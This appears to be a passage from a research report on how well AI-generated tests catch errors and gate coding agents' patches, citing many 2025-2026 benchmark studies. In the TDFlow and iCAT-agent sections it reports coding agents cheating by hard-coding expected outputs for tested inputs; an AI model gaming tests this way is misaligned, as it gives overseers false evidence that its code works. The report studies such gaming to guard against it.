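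The success of a retry also depends on what it receives from the earlier attempt. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026), Wang, Lyu and colleagues used a small model to stop attempts that seemed likely to fail, then started a new agent with the same model and a fresh budget. The new agent did not see the earlier conversation. It could inspect, apply or ignore the earlier code changes, and a message warned that they were unverified. With Qwen3.6-27B, this raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved from 66.6% to 71.8%. Restarting with nothing from the earlier attempt gave 66.8%.

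Wang and colleagues left out the earlier conversation because they had found that detailed summaries drew the new agent back into the old reasoning. This fits Verma's finding on anchoring, even though Verma's design works best without the failed code, which Wang's offers to the new agent. In a repository, the old changes can help the new agent find where to look, and because they start out switched off, it can read the task before deciding whether to use them. After a failed repair, a gate could likewise give a fresh sub-agent the task description and the failing tests, with the old code available on request.

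## How many real errors generated tests catch

Diagnosis and repair begin only after a test fails, so any error that the tests miss stays in the accepted code. It is hard to say how many errors tests miss, because studies of generated tests measure different things, and a test suite can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Four measures of a test suite

Line coverage is the share of the code's lines that run during the tests. Mutation testing plants small faults in a program and counts how many make a test fail, which testers call killing the mutant. Issue reproduction means using a user's bug report to write a test that fails on the buggy code and passes on the developers' fix. The most important figure for a gate is the share of unknown errors that the tests expose in code a model has just written, which is also the hardest to measure.

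| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Line coverage | Lines that the tests run | Whether any test checks the result |
| Planted faults killed | Deliberate faults that make a test fail | Errors unlike the planted ones, and errors already in the program |
| Reported bugs reproduced | Bugs that a test exposes before the fix and not after it | Errors that nobody has reported |
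| Unknown errors exposed | Wrong programs that fail a valid test | Errors that the study itself has no way to find |

Tests can reach 100% coverage, the first measure, and still miss a fault. In the interval function with the `<` fault, the tests for separate and overlapping intervals run every line and take both branches but don't detect the fault.

A subtler problem with mutation testing is that it can credit a test for enforcing a bug. Suppose a tool tries to plant a fault in the same function by changing `<` to `<=`, but the change actually corrects the function. A test that expects [1,3] and [3,5] to stay separate passes on the original and fails on the mutant, so it counts as a kill even though the test enforces the original bug. A mutation score is therefore only as reliable as the original program, and a gate is needed because nobody yet knows whether that program is correct.

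### Planted faults: SWE Atlas

In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 90 test-writing tasks in real software projects. Each task describes in ordinary language what to test. The agent has to find the relevant code, work out the edge cases, add tests and list them.

To pass a task, the agent's work must meet three conditions. First, a judge model must confirm that the list describes the tests accurately. Second, the tests must pass on the working code and fail once the researchers have replaced the relevant code with a stub that does nothing. Third, the judge model must find that the tests cover every required behaviour on a list written by software engineers.

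GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex did best, passing 44.4% of the tasks on average over three trials. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 43.3% with a minimal agent program and 38.5% in Claude Code. Today's scores are probably higher, because stronger models have appeared since, and on a subset of 30 tasks every Claude Opus release from August 2025 to April 2026 improved on the one before.

An agent fails the task if it leaves out a single required behaviour, even when its tests detect the stub, so the 44% is not a fault-detection rate. All eight models compared passed the stub check more often than the behaviour check, generally by 10 to 15 percentage points.

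Strong models sometimes fail even the stub check, which is more surprising because a function that does nothing is a much bigger fault than a wrong comparison. In one task, the function was supposed to process e-mail according to a user's rules, but the stub just returned 0. GPT-5.4 tested two messages that the user had already read, and asserted that the function returned 0, made no calls and left both messages in place, all of which is true of a function that does nothing. The engineers' own tests used unread messages that the function had to mark as read, or messages that it had to delete, so the stub failed at once.

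Raghavendra and colleagues repeatedly found that agents wrote many tests whose assertions were too weak to separate working code from broken code. The agents also tended to check what a function should do and rarely what it should leave alone. A validation agent can catch the worst cases with little effort, and without a correct version of the code, by running its new tests on an empty version of the function. Some good tests will pass on the empty version, such as a test that nothing changes when there is nothing to do, but at least one test for each behaviour the task asks for should fail.

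*SWE Atlas* is easier than a validation agent's job in one important way. The agents wrote tests for working code, so they could run a test and use the output as the expected result. The scores therefore mostly measure whether agents choose the right things to check, rather than whether they could work out the right answers from a description.

### Reported bugs: SWT-Bench

*SWT-Bench* (2024) collects real issues from popular Python projects. The agent gets the buggy code and the user's report. It succeeds if at least one of its tests fails on the buggy code and all of them pass on the developers' fix. The second condition matters when tests are used to accept or reject code, because a test that fails on the fix would reject correct code.

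Scores have risen quickly. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ReProAgent*, compare these results on SWT-Bench Verified, a subset that people have checked for clear descriptions:

| System | Model | Bugs reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| LIBRO | GPT-4o | 17.8% |
| OpenHands | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.7% |
| AssertFlip | GPT-4o | 45.5% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5-mini | 62.4% |
| ReProAgent | GPT-5-mini | 70.3% |

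Much of the progress seems to come from better models, since OpenHands more than doubled its score with a newer one. System design also matters. With the same model, GPT-5-mini, ReProAgent reproduced 58.4% of the bugs in SWT-Bench Lite, another subset, while OpenHands reproduced 38.0%.

ReProAgent looks for the faulty code, traces the likely cause, plans a test, and then writes and runs it. It revises any test that does not fail on the buggy code for the reason given in the bug report. Without this last stage of running and reviewing tests, the success rate with the Qwen3-Coder model fell from 60.1% to 22.9%. So most first drafts did not reproduce the bug, even after a careful analysis of it. The full procedure cost an average of 14 cents per bug.

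A system using Mistral's Devstral 2 has scored higher on SWT-Bench's leaderboard, at 89.1%. That score was apparently in a separate group for stand-alone scripts, which do not have to fit into a project's test framework.

SWT-Bench covers only Python, as does TDD-Bench-Verified, a similar benchmark that *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026) compares with it. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026) extends the task to other languages and includes newer models. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code succeeded on 65.3% of the benchmark's issues, and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 57.9% in the best of the agent programs it ran in. The issues differ from those in SWT-Bench, so these figures can't be used to compare newer models with older ones. Even when Claude Opus 5's tests failed to reproduce the bug, they raised coverage of the lines that the fix changed by 37% on average, which shows that a test can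 reach the right part of the code without detecting the error.

All these scores overstate how well generated tests would catch errors in new code, because the tests were generated from bug reports that describe the error. For example, one issue in the benchmark explains that Django, a Python web framework, turns an empty text label into a missing value when it stores a message and reads it back, and lists the commands that show this. An agent checking a sub-agent's first draft has no such description. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) also points out that a test that reproduces one symptom can pass even when the repair is only partial.

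### Why reproduction tests fail

Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench*, sorted 435 unsuccessful tests by cause. Their older model, GPT-4o-mini, often could not get its tests to run at all, so the results for GPT-5-mini are more informative. Its 227 unsuccessful tests, from two systems, divide like this:

| Cause | Tests |
|---|---|
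| Wrong use of a library | 57 |
| Broken test environment | 39 |
| Wrong assertion | 33 |
| Wrong input or stand-in object | 31 |
| Steps unrelated to the bug | 27 |
| Misunderstood requirement | 15 |
| Other mechanical problems | 25 |

A broken environment or a missing file usually shows up the first time the test runs. Wrong assertions, wrong inputs and unrelated steps, about 40% of the total, are more dangerous when tests decide whether code is accepted, because the faulty test can run normally and give a result that looks like any other.

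AssertFlip first writes a test that passes on the buggy code, which shows that the test works mechanically, and then reverses the assertion. With GPT-5-mini, it delivered 263 tests, of which 45 were unsuccessful. OpenHands, which writes the failing test directly, delivered 464 tests, of which 182 were unsuccessful. OpenHands therefore produced more successful tests, 282 against 218, but also four times as many unsuccessful ones.

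For a gate, the larger set is better only if the validation agent can recognise and repair the bad tests.

Filippelli and colleagues also added hints to the bug reports for 11 failed cases, and seven then succeeded. The hints worked in all three cases with a wrong assertion and both cases with a wrong input, but in only two of six where the model had misused a library. One hint was that the assertions should reflect every file format the function could return. The researchers already knew why each test had failed, and some cases might have succeeded on a second attempt without a hint. Still, a good task description contains this kind of hint, and a coordinating agent could state the expected behaviour just as explicitly when it assigns the work.

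### Unknown errors in plausible programs

The study closest to the real problem of gating sub-agent code is *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026). It used 41 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, all published after the training cutoff of the model that wrote the tests. Several models wrote 1,964 programs for these problems, and 596 of them compiled and passed the sample tests in the problem statements. Those 596 resemble the code that a sub-agent hands over, which looks right and works on the examples.

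At least 63 of the 596 programs were wrong. An agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, wrote up to 50 test inputs for each problem after seeing only the problem statement and one correct human solution. Its inputs exposed about 60 of those 63 programs (95.2%). The CodeContests+ generator, the strongest of five other methods, exposed about 51 (80.9%).

The size of the difference is uncertain because the wrong programs came from few problems. Its 95% confidence interval is 2.8 to 33.1 percentage points. With only 20 inputs per problem, the agent still led, but the difference could have been due to chance.

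The 95.2% is also relative, because a program counted as wrong only if at least one of the methods exposed it. The total therefore leaves out any errors that all of them missed. This did not favour the agent in the comparison, because the other methods together exposed all 63 wrong programs.

Another experiment asked how much of the advantage came from working as an agent. The researchers used a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in different ways on 62 wrong programs:

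| How the model produced the inputs | Wrong programs exposed with 50 inputs |
|---|---|
| CodeContests+ generator | 41.4% |
| One answer, with nothing run | 66.5% |
| A mixture of four such answers | 79.0% |
| Agent that could run code and revise | 90.3% |

Combining four independent answers closed about half of the gap between a single answer and the agent, so part of the agent's advantage may come from more varied inputs. The comparison also did not control for the amount of compute used.

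A lack of variety also explains why random inputs fall short. On a separate collection of wrong programs, one random input caught more than one input from the agent. But more random inputs soon added almost nothing, while each additional input from the agent added nearly six times as much. Since random inputs are easy to generate, a validation agent can use them too and focus its own effort on the cases they rarely reach.

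### Errors that human-written tests had accepted

The best results for generated tests come from code that had already passed tests written by people. Xie and colleagues tested 20,375 programs, from 106 problems, that the contest site AtCoder had accepted as correct. They confirmed that 589 of these programs (2.9%) were wrong, using inputs written by Codex with GPT-5.4. Five agents together exposed at least 906 wrong programs.

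The agents' tests caught real errors that experts' tests had missed, but they did not replace the experts' tests. In a rerun that ignored time-outs, the official tests caught 93.6% of the programs that AtCoder had rejected. Each of the five agents' test sets caught between 91.9% and 93.2%, and the same number of random inputs caught 82.7%. The official tests also caught 1,136 wrong programs that Codex's inputs missed. Because each kind of test catches errors the other misses, a gate that already has human-written tests should keep them and add generated ones.

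Generated tests also catch errors in larger software projects. *UTBoost* (2025) describes a system that reads a repository and writes additional tests for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs. The system found 36 tasks with insufficient human-written tests and 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as correct. Correcting these errors affected 40.9% of the leaderboard entries for SWE-bench Lite and 24.4% of those for SWE-bench Verified.

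Filtering code with generated tests can also raise precision, the share of accepted code that is correct. In *SWT-Bench*, filtering proposed repairs this way doubled the precision of SWE-Agent, an early coding agent. A filter can also reject many correct repairs, so higher precision alone does not mean that more tasks succeed.

### The inputs that expose faults have the hardest answers

Xie and colleagues measured how well agents choose test inputs, without asking them for the expected results. The expected results came from accepted human solutions, three on Codeforces and eight on AtCoder, but a validation agent rarely has even one accepted solution to check against.

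This removes the harder part of the problem, which is predicting the correct results. The inputs most likely to expose a fault are often the ones whose results are hardest for a test writer to predict, as with AgentCoder's wrong boundary tests.

As an invented example, suppose an ordinary test triggers the fault in 5% of wrong programs and has the right expected result 98% of the time. A boundary test triggers the fault in 50% of wrong programs but has the right expected result only 70% of the time. If the two chances are independent within each kind of test, the ordinary test properly detects 4.9% of wrong programs and the boundary test 35%. The boundary test also rejects 30% of correct programs, compared with 2% for the ordinary test. Choosing harder inputs therefore lowers both α and β.

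Tests can catch a far smaller share of faults when models must supply the expected results themselves. In the study of coding before testing, even tests written from the description alone caught only about 25% of the faults, although those faults were chosen to be hard.

Expected results need checking even when they come from people. Codex's test inputs for AtCoder problems initially produced 729 repeatable failures in accepted programs. The researchers withdrew 125 of these (17%) after a larger sample of accepted programs agreed with the failing program rather than the eight reference solutions. All but two of these false alarms came from a single problem. Another 15 failures were harmless rounding differences.

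Invalid inputs were a bigger problem. For agents other than Codex, the researchers discarded 1,094 apparent errors, more than the 906 they confirmed, because every input that exposed them broke the rules in the problem statement. If the statement says a list has no repeated values, failing on a list with repeats is not an error. The researchers had a model write a small checking program for each problem from the statement alone, and ignored any failure on an input that the checker rejected. A validation agent can do the same. For `merge`, the checker would reject an interval such as [5,2], whose end comes before its start.

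When there is no trusted solution, one option is to generate several programs and take their most common output as the expected result. Xie and colleagues' data suggest this might work well. They compared the outputs of model-written programs on 1,795 of the agent's Codeforces inputs, and a wrong output was more common than the right one on only 15.

That figure is encouraging, but the voters had all passed the sample tests, and most such programs on these problems had no known error. In the 15 exceptions, several programs shared the same wrong answer, a weakness that CodeT's voting method also has. Voting works well when most programs get a task right, which is also when a gate has the fewest errors to catch.

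### Tests that agents write in open projects

Benchmarks show what agents can do when someone asks for a good test. Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Test Presence*, looked at what they write in ordinary work. They compared 179,732 test files from agents' contributions to open-source projects with 24,941 files from people's contributions. A program scanned the code for certain patterns without running it:

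| Pattern | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Assertions that check a specific result | 88.1% | 85.4% |
| Kinds of edge case per file | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Signs of possible flakiness per file | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The figures for agents come from a random sample the same size as the human set. Jhanglani and colleagues conclude that agents test more edge cases, such as zero or an empty list, but write less stable tests. Agents' test files more often used random values and read or wrote files on disk, either of which can make a test's result vary between runs.

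The comparison is less reliable than its size suggests. The program found recognisable assertions in only 7% of the human files and 16% of the agent files, partly because it could not properly read the plain `assert` statements that `pytest` uses. The researchers say this rules out a direct comparison of assertion quality. It may also distort the other two rows, since the program would find more edge cases and signs of flakiness in files with more test code it recognises.

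A test can show signs of flakiness without being flaky. For example, a test that writes to a temporary file and deletes it afterwards may be stable. The researchers planned to run 1,000 suspicious tests from each group 100 times, but they report no confirmed rate of flakiness. For now, the study is useful in practice as a list of things to look for. A validation agent should fix the random seed and keep each test's files in a separate temporary folder.

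### Tests for code that changes

A sub-agent often edits existing code, so the tests have to distinguish intended changes from accidental ones. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* examined this with eight models and short Java and Python programs. For each model, the researchers kept 100 programs that passed every generated test. They then made small edits to these programs and had the model write new tests from the edited code alone.

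Some edits changed the program's behaviour, for example by ending a loop one step early. On average, 66.5% of the new tests passed on these edited programs. Of the 23,977 tests that failed, 23,737 ran the edited part of the code and passed on the original program, so the models had still written tests for the old behaviour.

Those failures would be correct detections if the sub-agent had shortened the loop by accident, but false rejections if the coordinating agent had asked for the change. The code looks the same in both cases, so the validation agent needs to see the request behind the edit.

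The models also missed parts of the new behaviour. They wrote slightly more tests, but branch coverage, the share of the program's decision outcomes that the tests exercise, fell from 76.1% to 60.6%.

Other edits, such as renaming a variable or adding an empty `else` branch, left the behaviour unchanged, but the pass rate still fell from 100% to 78.9%. Every one of these failures would be a false rejection, though the edits probably didn't cause all of them. The researchers had selected programs on which the model's first tests all passed, and some of those passes must have been luck. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, they went through 2,155 Python programs to find 100. A second set of tests for the same unedited programs would also have contained some mistakes.

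Pass rates varied widely between models. After edits that preserved behaviour, 90.9% of GPT-5 Mini's tests passed, compared with 55.9% for Nemotron-3-Nano, a small open model. GPT-5.2 had the highest line coverage on the original programs, but its pass rate fell to 56.2% after edits that changed behaviour, compared with 82.9% for GPT-5 Mini.

Writing a new suite after each edit also lost useful tests. When the edit had not changed the code's behaviour, only 18.1% of the tests had a counterpart in the other suite that ran the same lines, and branch coverage fell to 69.2%. A gate should therefore keep the tests that earlier, accepted code passed, and the validation agent should add to them instead of writing a new suite.

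## Whether generated tests raise success on whole repositories

Generated tests can catch real errors and still leave an agent's success rate almost unchanged. On a repository task, the agent succeeds if its patch, the finished change to the code, passes the benchmark's reference tests. Catching an error helps only if the agent would otherwise have missed it, acts on the failed test, and fixes the code.

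### From a caught error to a solved task

Suppose an agent solves 70 of 100 tasks without writing any tests. Generated tests then expose faults in 10 of the 30 wrong patches, but the project's own tests, which the agent runs anyway, would have exposed four of those. Of the other six patches, the agent repairs three, tries and fails to repair two, and leaves one unchanged because it ignores the failing test. A wrong test also leads it to break one correct patch. The total rises only from 70 to 72, although the generated tests exposed faults in a third of the wrong patches.

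A gain this small is hard to detect because the same agent often gets different results when it repeats a task. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, estimated the necessary sample size from runs of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. With one run per task under each of two conditions, a study needs about 1,200 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference. With eight runs per task in total instead of two, about 300 tasks would be enough. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and most studies run each condition once, so a finding of "no significant difference" does not rule out a modest gain or loss.

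### Asking agents to write more or fewer tests

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this question. It covers 5,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, all with mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets a model work on a repository through shell commands. The standard prompt recommends testing edge cases but doesn't require it or specify how to do it.

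In the first 3,000 attempts, six models each tried all 500 tasks with the standard prompt:

| Model | Tasks solved | Tasks with a new test file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 62.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 2.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4% | 97.6% |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0% | 98.6% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0% | 88.4% |

GPT-5.2 wrote test files for only 12 tasks, yet it came within three points of the best model. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of writing tests. Comparing the tasks a single model solved with those it failed doesn't isolate the effect either, but those differences are small. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files for 85% of the tasks it solved and 80% of those it failed. Agents that wrote tests ran them an average of 6.5 times on tasks they failed and 4.8 times on tasks they solved, probably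 because they kept trying on hard tasks.

GPT-5.2 may have used tests despite its low rate of test writing, because the researchers counted only new Python files with names such as `test_fix.py`. They did not count runs of the project's existing tests or short checks typed directly into the shell.

Many of the new files would make poor gates because they mostly print values instead of checking them. In the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of five assertions and 20 statements that print a value. An assertion fails automatically when a value is wrong, but a wrong printed value has no effect unless the agent notices it. Printing is still useful for investigating how a program behaves, which may have been the main purpose of the files.

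The other 2,000 attempts came from an experiment with the prompt. Chen, Peng and colleagues asked two models that left room for more tests to write at least one new test file per task. They told two models that wrote many tests not to write any:

| Model and instruction | Tasks where the model started or stopped as asked | Solved before | Solved after | 95% interval for the change, in points | Change in input tokens |
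|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, no new tests | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, no new tests | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in tasks solved is statistically significant. GPT-5.2 solved 27 tasks that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved, so its total stayed the same although 54 outcomes changed. Kimi K2 Thinking used about half as many input tokens when it wrote no new tests. That saving would be worthwhile if skipping the tests did not reduce the number of tasks solved, but the interval for that change includes a loss of 6.4 points, or 32 tasks.

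Both models that stopped writing tests did somewhat worse. Together they solved 91 tasks they had previously failed and failed 113 they had previously solved, an imbalance that would arise by chance about one time in seven if the outcomes were independent. DeepSeek solved 21 fewer of the 373 tasks on which it actually stopped writing test files, but those tasks are a biased sample. In the original runs, DeepSeek had solved 63% of the tasks for which it wrote test files and only 40% of the others. Because the 373 tasks all came from the more successful group, some decline was likely on a second run, whatever the prompt.

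Each model tried each task once per prompt, and some of the original runs used older versions of mini-SWE-agent. The main limitation for this report is that an agent could submit a patch even when its own tests failed. The experiment therefore measures the effect of encouraging an agent to write its own tests, which may differ greatly from the effect of a separate validation agent that can block its work.

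### Taking away the ability to run code

No direct replication on a newer benchmark seems to have appeared. The closest experiment is by Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, who tried to stop agents from running the project's code at all. They told the agents not to run tests and left the packages that each project needs uninstalled. The tasks were the first 100 in SWE-bench Verified and the first 100 in SWE-bench Lite:

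| Agent and model | Benchmark | Solved without running code | Solved with no restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Lite | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 64% | 67% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Lite | 74% | 73% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Verified | 73% | 75% |

The four differences average 1.25 points, and none is significant. Claude Code used less than half as many tokens when told not to run code. It did not fully obey, so the researchers repeated its Verified tasks with the test commands blocked. It then solved 63%, four points less than with no restriction. With only 100 tasks per comparison, the data rule out a difference of more than five points only for Codex on Verified.

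The failed attempts help explain why running code made so little difference. Depending on the agent and benchmark, 81% to 100% of the wrong patches had passed the agent's own checks, so by the end those checks exposed few of the remaining errors. That would mean an α of at least 0.81, but the agents may have revised these final patches until their checks passed. A check on the first draft would probably have caught a larger share of the wrong patches.

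OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a weaker agent using an open model from 2024, failed for a different reason. It solved about 10% of the tasks whether or not it could run code. Only 11% of its wrong patches had passed its own checks, so it usually detected a problem but could not fix it. Better tests would help this agent less than they would help the strong ones.

OpenCode solved the most tasks, 14% of one set and 17% of the other, when its prompt allowed only one test run. Lin and colleagues suggest that unrestricted test output had taken up too much of the model's limited context. But OpenCode ignored the limit and launched between 11 and 13 test commands per task, about as many as without it, so the reason for the improvement is unclear.

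Yang and colleagues found a similar weakness in newer open models. The reference tests failed in about 30% of the runs where an agent saw its tests pass. Most of those passes came from the projects' existing tests, so the 30% figure doesn't measure generated tests alone. It is also the share of passing code that was wrong, not α.

Agents that kept testing after a pass often left the patch unchanged. In runs where a test passed, Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent issued another 18 commands after the first pass, which accounted for 42% of the cost. In 80% to 87% of those runs, it submitted the patch it already had. Some agents did harm by continuing. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's later changes broke more patches than they repaired.

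### Making the verdict binding

A validation agent that can reject a patch removes one weakness of optional tests, because the coding agent can no longer ignore a failure. Chen, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution*, describe such a system, called iCAT-agent. It works as follows:

1. A checker decides whether the bug report names the faulty file and function, describes the repair and explains how to reproduce the bug. If anything is missing, an Explorer agent first searches the repository for it.
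2. A Validator writes tests from the report and the old code, without seeing the patch. At least one test must fail on the old code.
3. A Patch Editor works at the same time on a repair, which it sends to the Validator.
4. The Validator runs its own tests and related existing tests on the patch. It reports which behaviour still fails but never shows the Patch Editor the test code.
5. If the same failure keeps returning, the Validator checks whether its test is wrong.

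Hiding the tests makes it harder for the Patch Editor to write code that satisfies an assertion without fixing the bug. The last step matters because the Validator makes mistakes. In one task, its test replaced an entire configuration, which removed a default value. The Validator corrected the test after several failures.

The Validator can also catch partial fixes. In a Django task, two functions mishandled the same kind of URL pattern, and Mini-SWE-agent fixed only one. The Validator tested the behaviour at the end of the pattern and rejected partial fixes until the Patch Editor had changed both functions.

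The system solved more tasks than the alternatives with the same model, both on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 tasks in several programming languages:

| Benchmark and model | Compared with | Score of that system | iCAT-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, MiniMax M2.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 75.8% | 79.4% |
| Verified, GPT-5-mini | mini-SWE-agent | 56.2% | 64.6% |
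| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-agent | 43.7% | 62.2% |
| Pro, GPT-5.4 | mini-SWE-agent | 59.1% | 67.4% |
| Pro, GPT-5.4 | Claude Code with sub-agents | 61.1% | 67.4% |

These gains are much larger than the changes in the prompt experiment, but the Validator is only one of the differences between the systems. No version of iCAT-agent ran without it, so its share of the gains is unknown. To test the checker, not the generated tests, the researchers sent 60 well-described tasks from each benchmark through the Explorer anyway. This reduced the number solved from 30 to 27 on Verified, left it at 30 on Pro, and raised the cost by about a fifth.

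The comparison with Claude Code suggests that adding a validation agent is not enough by itself. Chen, Ahmad and colleagues gave Claude Code separate sub-agents for exploring, editing and validating, coordinated by a central agent. It scored only two points higher than mini-SWE-agent, which had no separate validator. iCAT-agent scored six points higher still, which the researchers attribute to keeping its agents' contexts apart. That fits the evidence that tests are better when their writer has not seen the code, but iCAT-agent and Claude Code also differ in their tools and prompts.

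They also report that the Validator's tests failed on the old code and passed on the accepted patch in about 75% to 80% of tasks. This is weak evidence that the tests were correct, because the same result can occur when both agents misread the task in the same way. Running the tests on the developers' own fix, as SWT-Bench does, would be a better measure.

One of iCAT-agent's failures shows why an accepted patch must not change. In another Django task, the Patch Editor wrote the correct one-line repair and the Validator's tests passed. The Patch Editor then added an unrelated change, which stopped Django from detecting some renamed fields. The tests did not cover that behaviour, and the submitted patch failed. A controller that submitted the version the Validator had accepted would have solved the task.

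*Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) gives more direct evidence on the value of careful test writing. It describes DeskCheck, a system whose sub-agents reason through the code before they act. In validation, they work out inputs and expected outputs before writing the tests. On a subset of SWE-bench Pro with the model MiniMax-M3, a version without any of this reasoning still wrote and ran tests, but it solved 53% of tasks, the same as mini-SWE-agent. Restoring the reasoning in finding the fault, repairing it and auditing the patch raised the score to 61%. Restoring it in validation raised the score to 68%, the largest single gain.

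Both versions of the system generated tests, but the one that reasoned more about the tests' expected results scored seven points higher. The extra reasoning may also have helped in other ways, such as by giving the model more computing time. The researchers also restored the steps in a fixed order, so the last step might have added less without the earlier ones. Still, this comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of test quality than one between two entirely different systems.

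### Starting with tests that are right

In *TDFlow*, Han, Maddikayala and colleagues (2025) gave a system the right tests from the start. TDFlow is a fixed program that coordinates several sub-agents. One reads the repository and proposes a patch. If tests fail, separate sub-agents examine each failure with a debugger and write reports, which the first sub-agent uses to propose its next patch. This repeats up to ten times. The tests can come from people, or another sub-agent can write them from the bug report.

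On SWE-bench Verified, with GPT-5 as the main model, the source of the tests made a large difference:

| Tests that TDFlow worked with | Tasks solved | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 94.3% | $1.01 |
| Human-written, without the debugging sub-agents | 87.2% | $0.73 |
| Generated by Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.0% | $4.12 |

The human-written tests were the benchmark's own reference tests, so TDFlow had access to the exact tests its patch had to pass. The 94.3% therefore measures how well it can make known tests pass, which is easier than solving a task from its description. An agent might also cheat, for example by returning the expected answer for the tested input. Three programmers checked 800 runs on SWE-bench Lite and Verified for cheating and found seven cases, which the researchers counted as failures. The results leave out 45 of the 500 Verified tasks because TDFlow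 could not run their tests individually.

Han and colleagues then checked whether each generated test was valid, meaning that it failed before the developers' repair and passed after it. TDFlow solved 93.3% of the tasks where every generated test was valid, nearly matching its success rate with human-written tests. The success rate fell as the share of invalid tests rose and dropped sharply where no test was valid.

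Han and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is writing tests, rather than making them pass. The evidence only partly supports this, because tasks with clear descriptions are probably easier both to test and to repair, so the 93.3% may come from an easier group of tasks. Unlike iCAT-agent, TDFlow also could not correct a wrong test later, and the researchers think this is the main reason it did worse than other leading systems when it wrote its own tests. The 68.0% does not show whether generated tests helped or hurt, because no comparison left out the tests.

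Good tests are of limited use to an agent that can't fix the code when they fail. Han and colleagues gave five systems, all using GPT-4.1, the human-written tests from SWE-bench Lite. OpenHands solved 47.8% of the tasks, SWE-agent 49.0% and TDFlow 88.8%. Some of the difference may come from omitted tasks, since the OpenHands figure covers only 201 of the 300 and the TDFlow figure 278. Even so, a gap of about 40 points with the same tests and model suggests that how a system responds to failures matters a great deal.

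### Choosing among several patches

Tests can also raise success without any repair, by selecting one patch from several, as in CodeMonkeys (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025). No agent has to understand why a patch failed, because the system only needs to choose a better one. Yang and colleagues cite CodeMonkeys among systems that raised their success rate by sampling several runs and choosing between them with generated tests or a trained judge.

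Tests cannot rank patches that all pass them. R2E-Gym (2025) therefore combines generated tests with a model that scores each patch without running it. Each method can catch some of the other's mistakes. For example, a valid test can expose a faulty patch that the model scored highly because it was well written.

As with repair, a comparison with a single attempt does not account for the computing time of the extra attempts. A fair comparison uses the same set of patches and changes only how one is chosen, with random choice as the baseline.

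Selecting among patches can help only if some are correct and others are not. Yang and colleagues tried selecting among the successive patches from a single run. If the agent changed its patch after the tests last passed, they submitted the version that had passed. For Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, this raised the success rate by at most 0.4 points, because the agent rarely changed its patch after the tests passed and so the rule rarely applied.

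### What the benchmarks can hide

All these results depend on reference tests that are themselves unreliable. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious problems in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks:

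| Problem | Share of the audited tasks |
|---|---|
| The tests require details of the implementation that the description doesn't specify | 35.5% |
| The tests check extra behaviour that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other problems | 5.1% |

The audited tasks were unusually hard, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Still, the 82 flawed tasks are 16% of the 500, and the remaining 362 may contain more. In one flawed task, the reference tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the description. A patch that solves the problem but gives the function another name therefore fails. If a validation agent correctly accepts this patch, the study records a false acceptance.

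Such tasks reduce the measured benefit of good generated tests. If the outcome of 82 tasks never changed, a gain of 2.4 points on the other 418 would be only 2.0 points across all 500. Some of TDFlow's 26-point advantage with human-written tests may also come from such tasks, because human-written tests reveal the missing function name and tests generated from the description cannot. That part of the advantage would come from extra information, not from better testing.

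OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce specific details of a task or its repair. GPT-5.2 wrote out the exact repair for a Django bug when given a short hint. It also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions.

A model that remembers a repair has little need for tests, so the studies by Chen, Peng and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues may understate the value of testing unfamiliar code. Lin and colleagues checked for such recall by comparing the patches that agents wrote with and without running code. The two patches were identical in 24% of cases for Claude Code and 1% for Codex. Word-for-word recall is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation, but a model could remember where the fault is and still write the repair differently.

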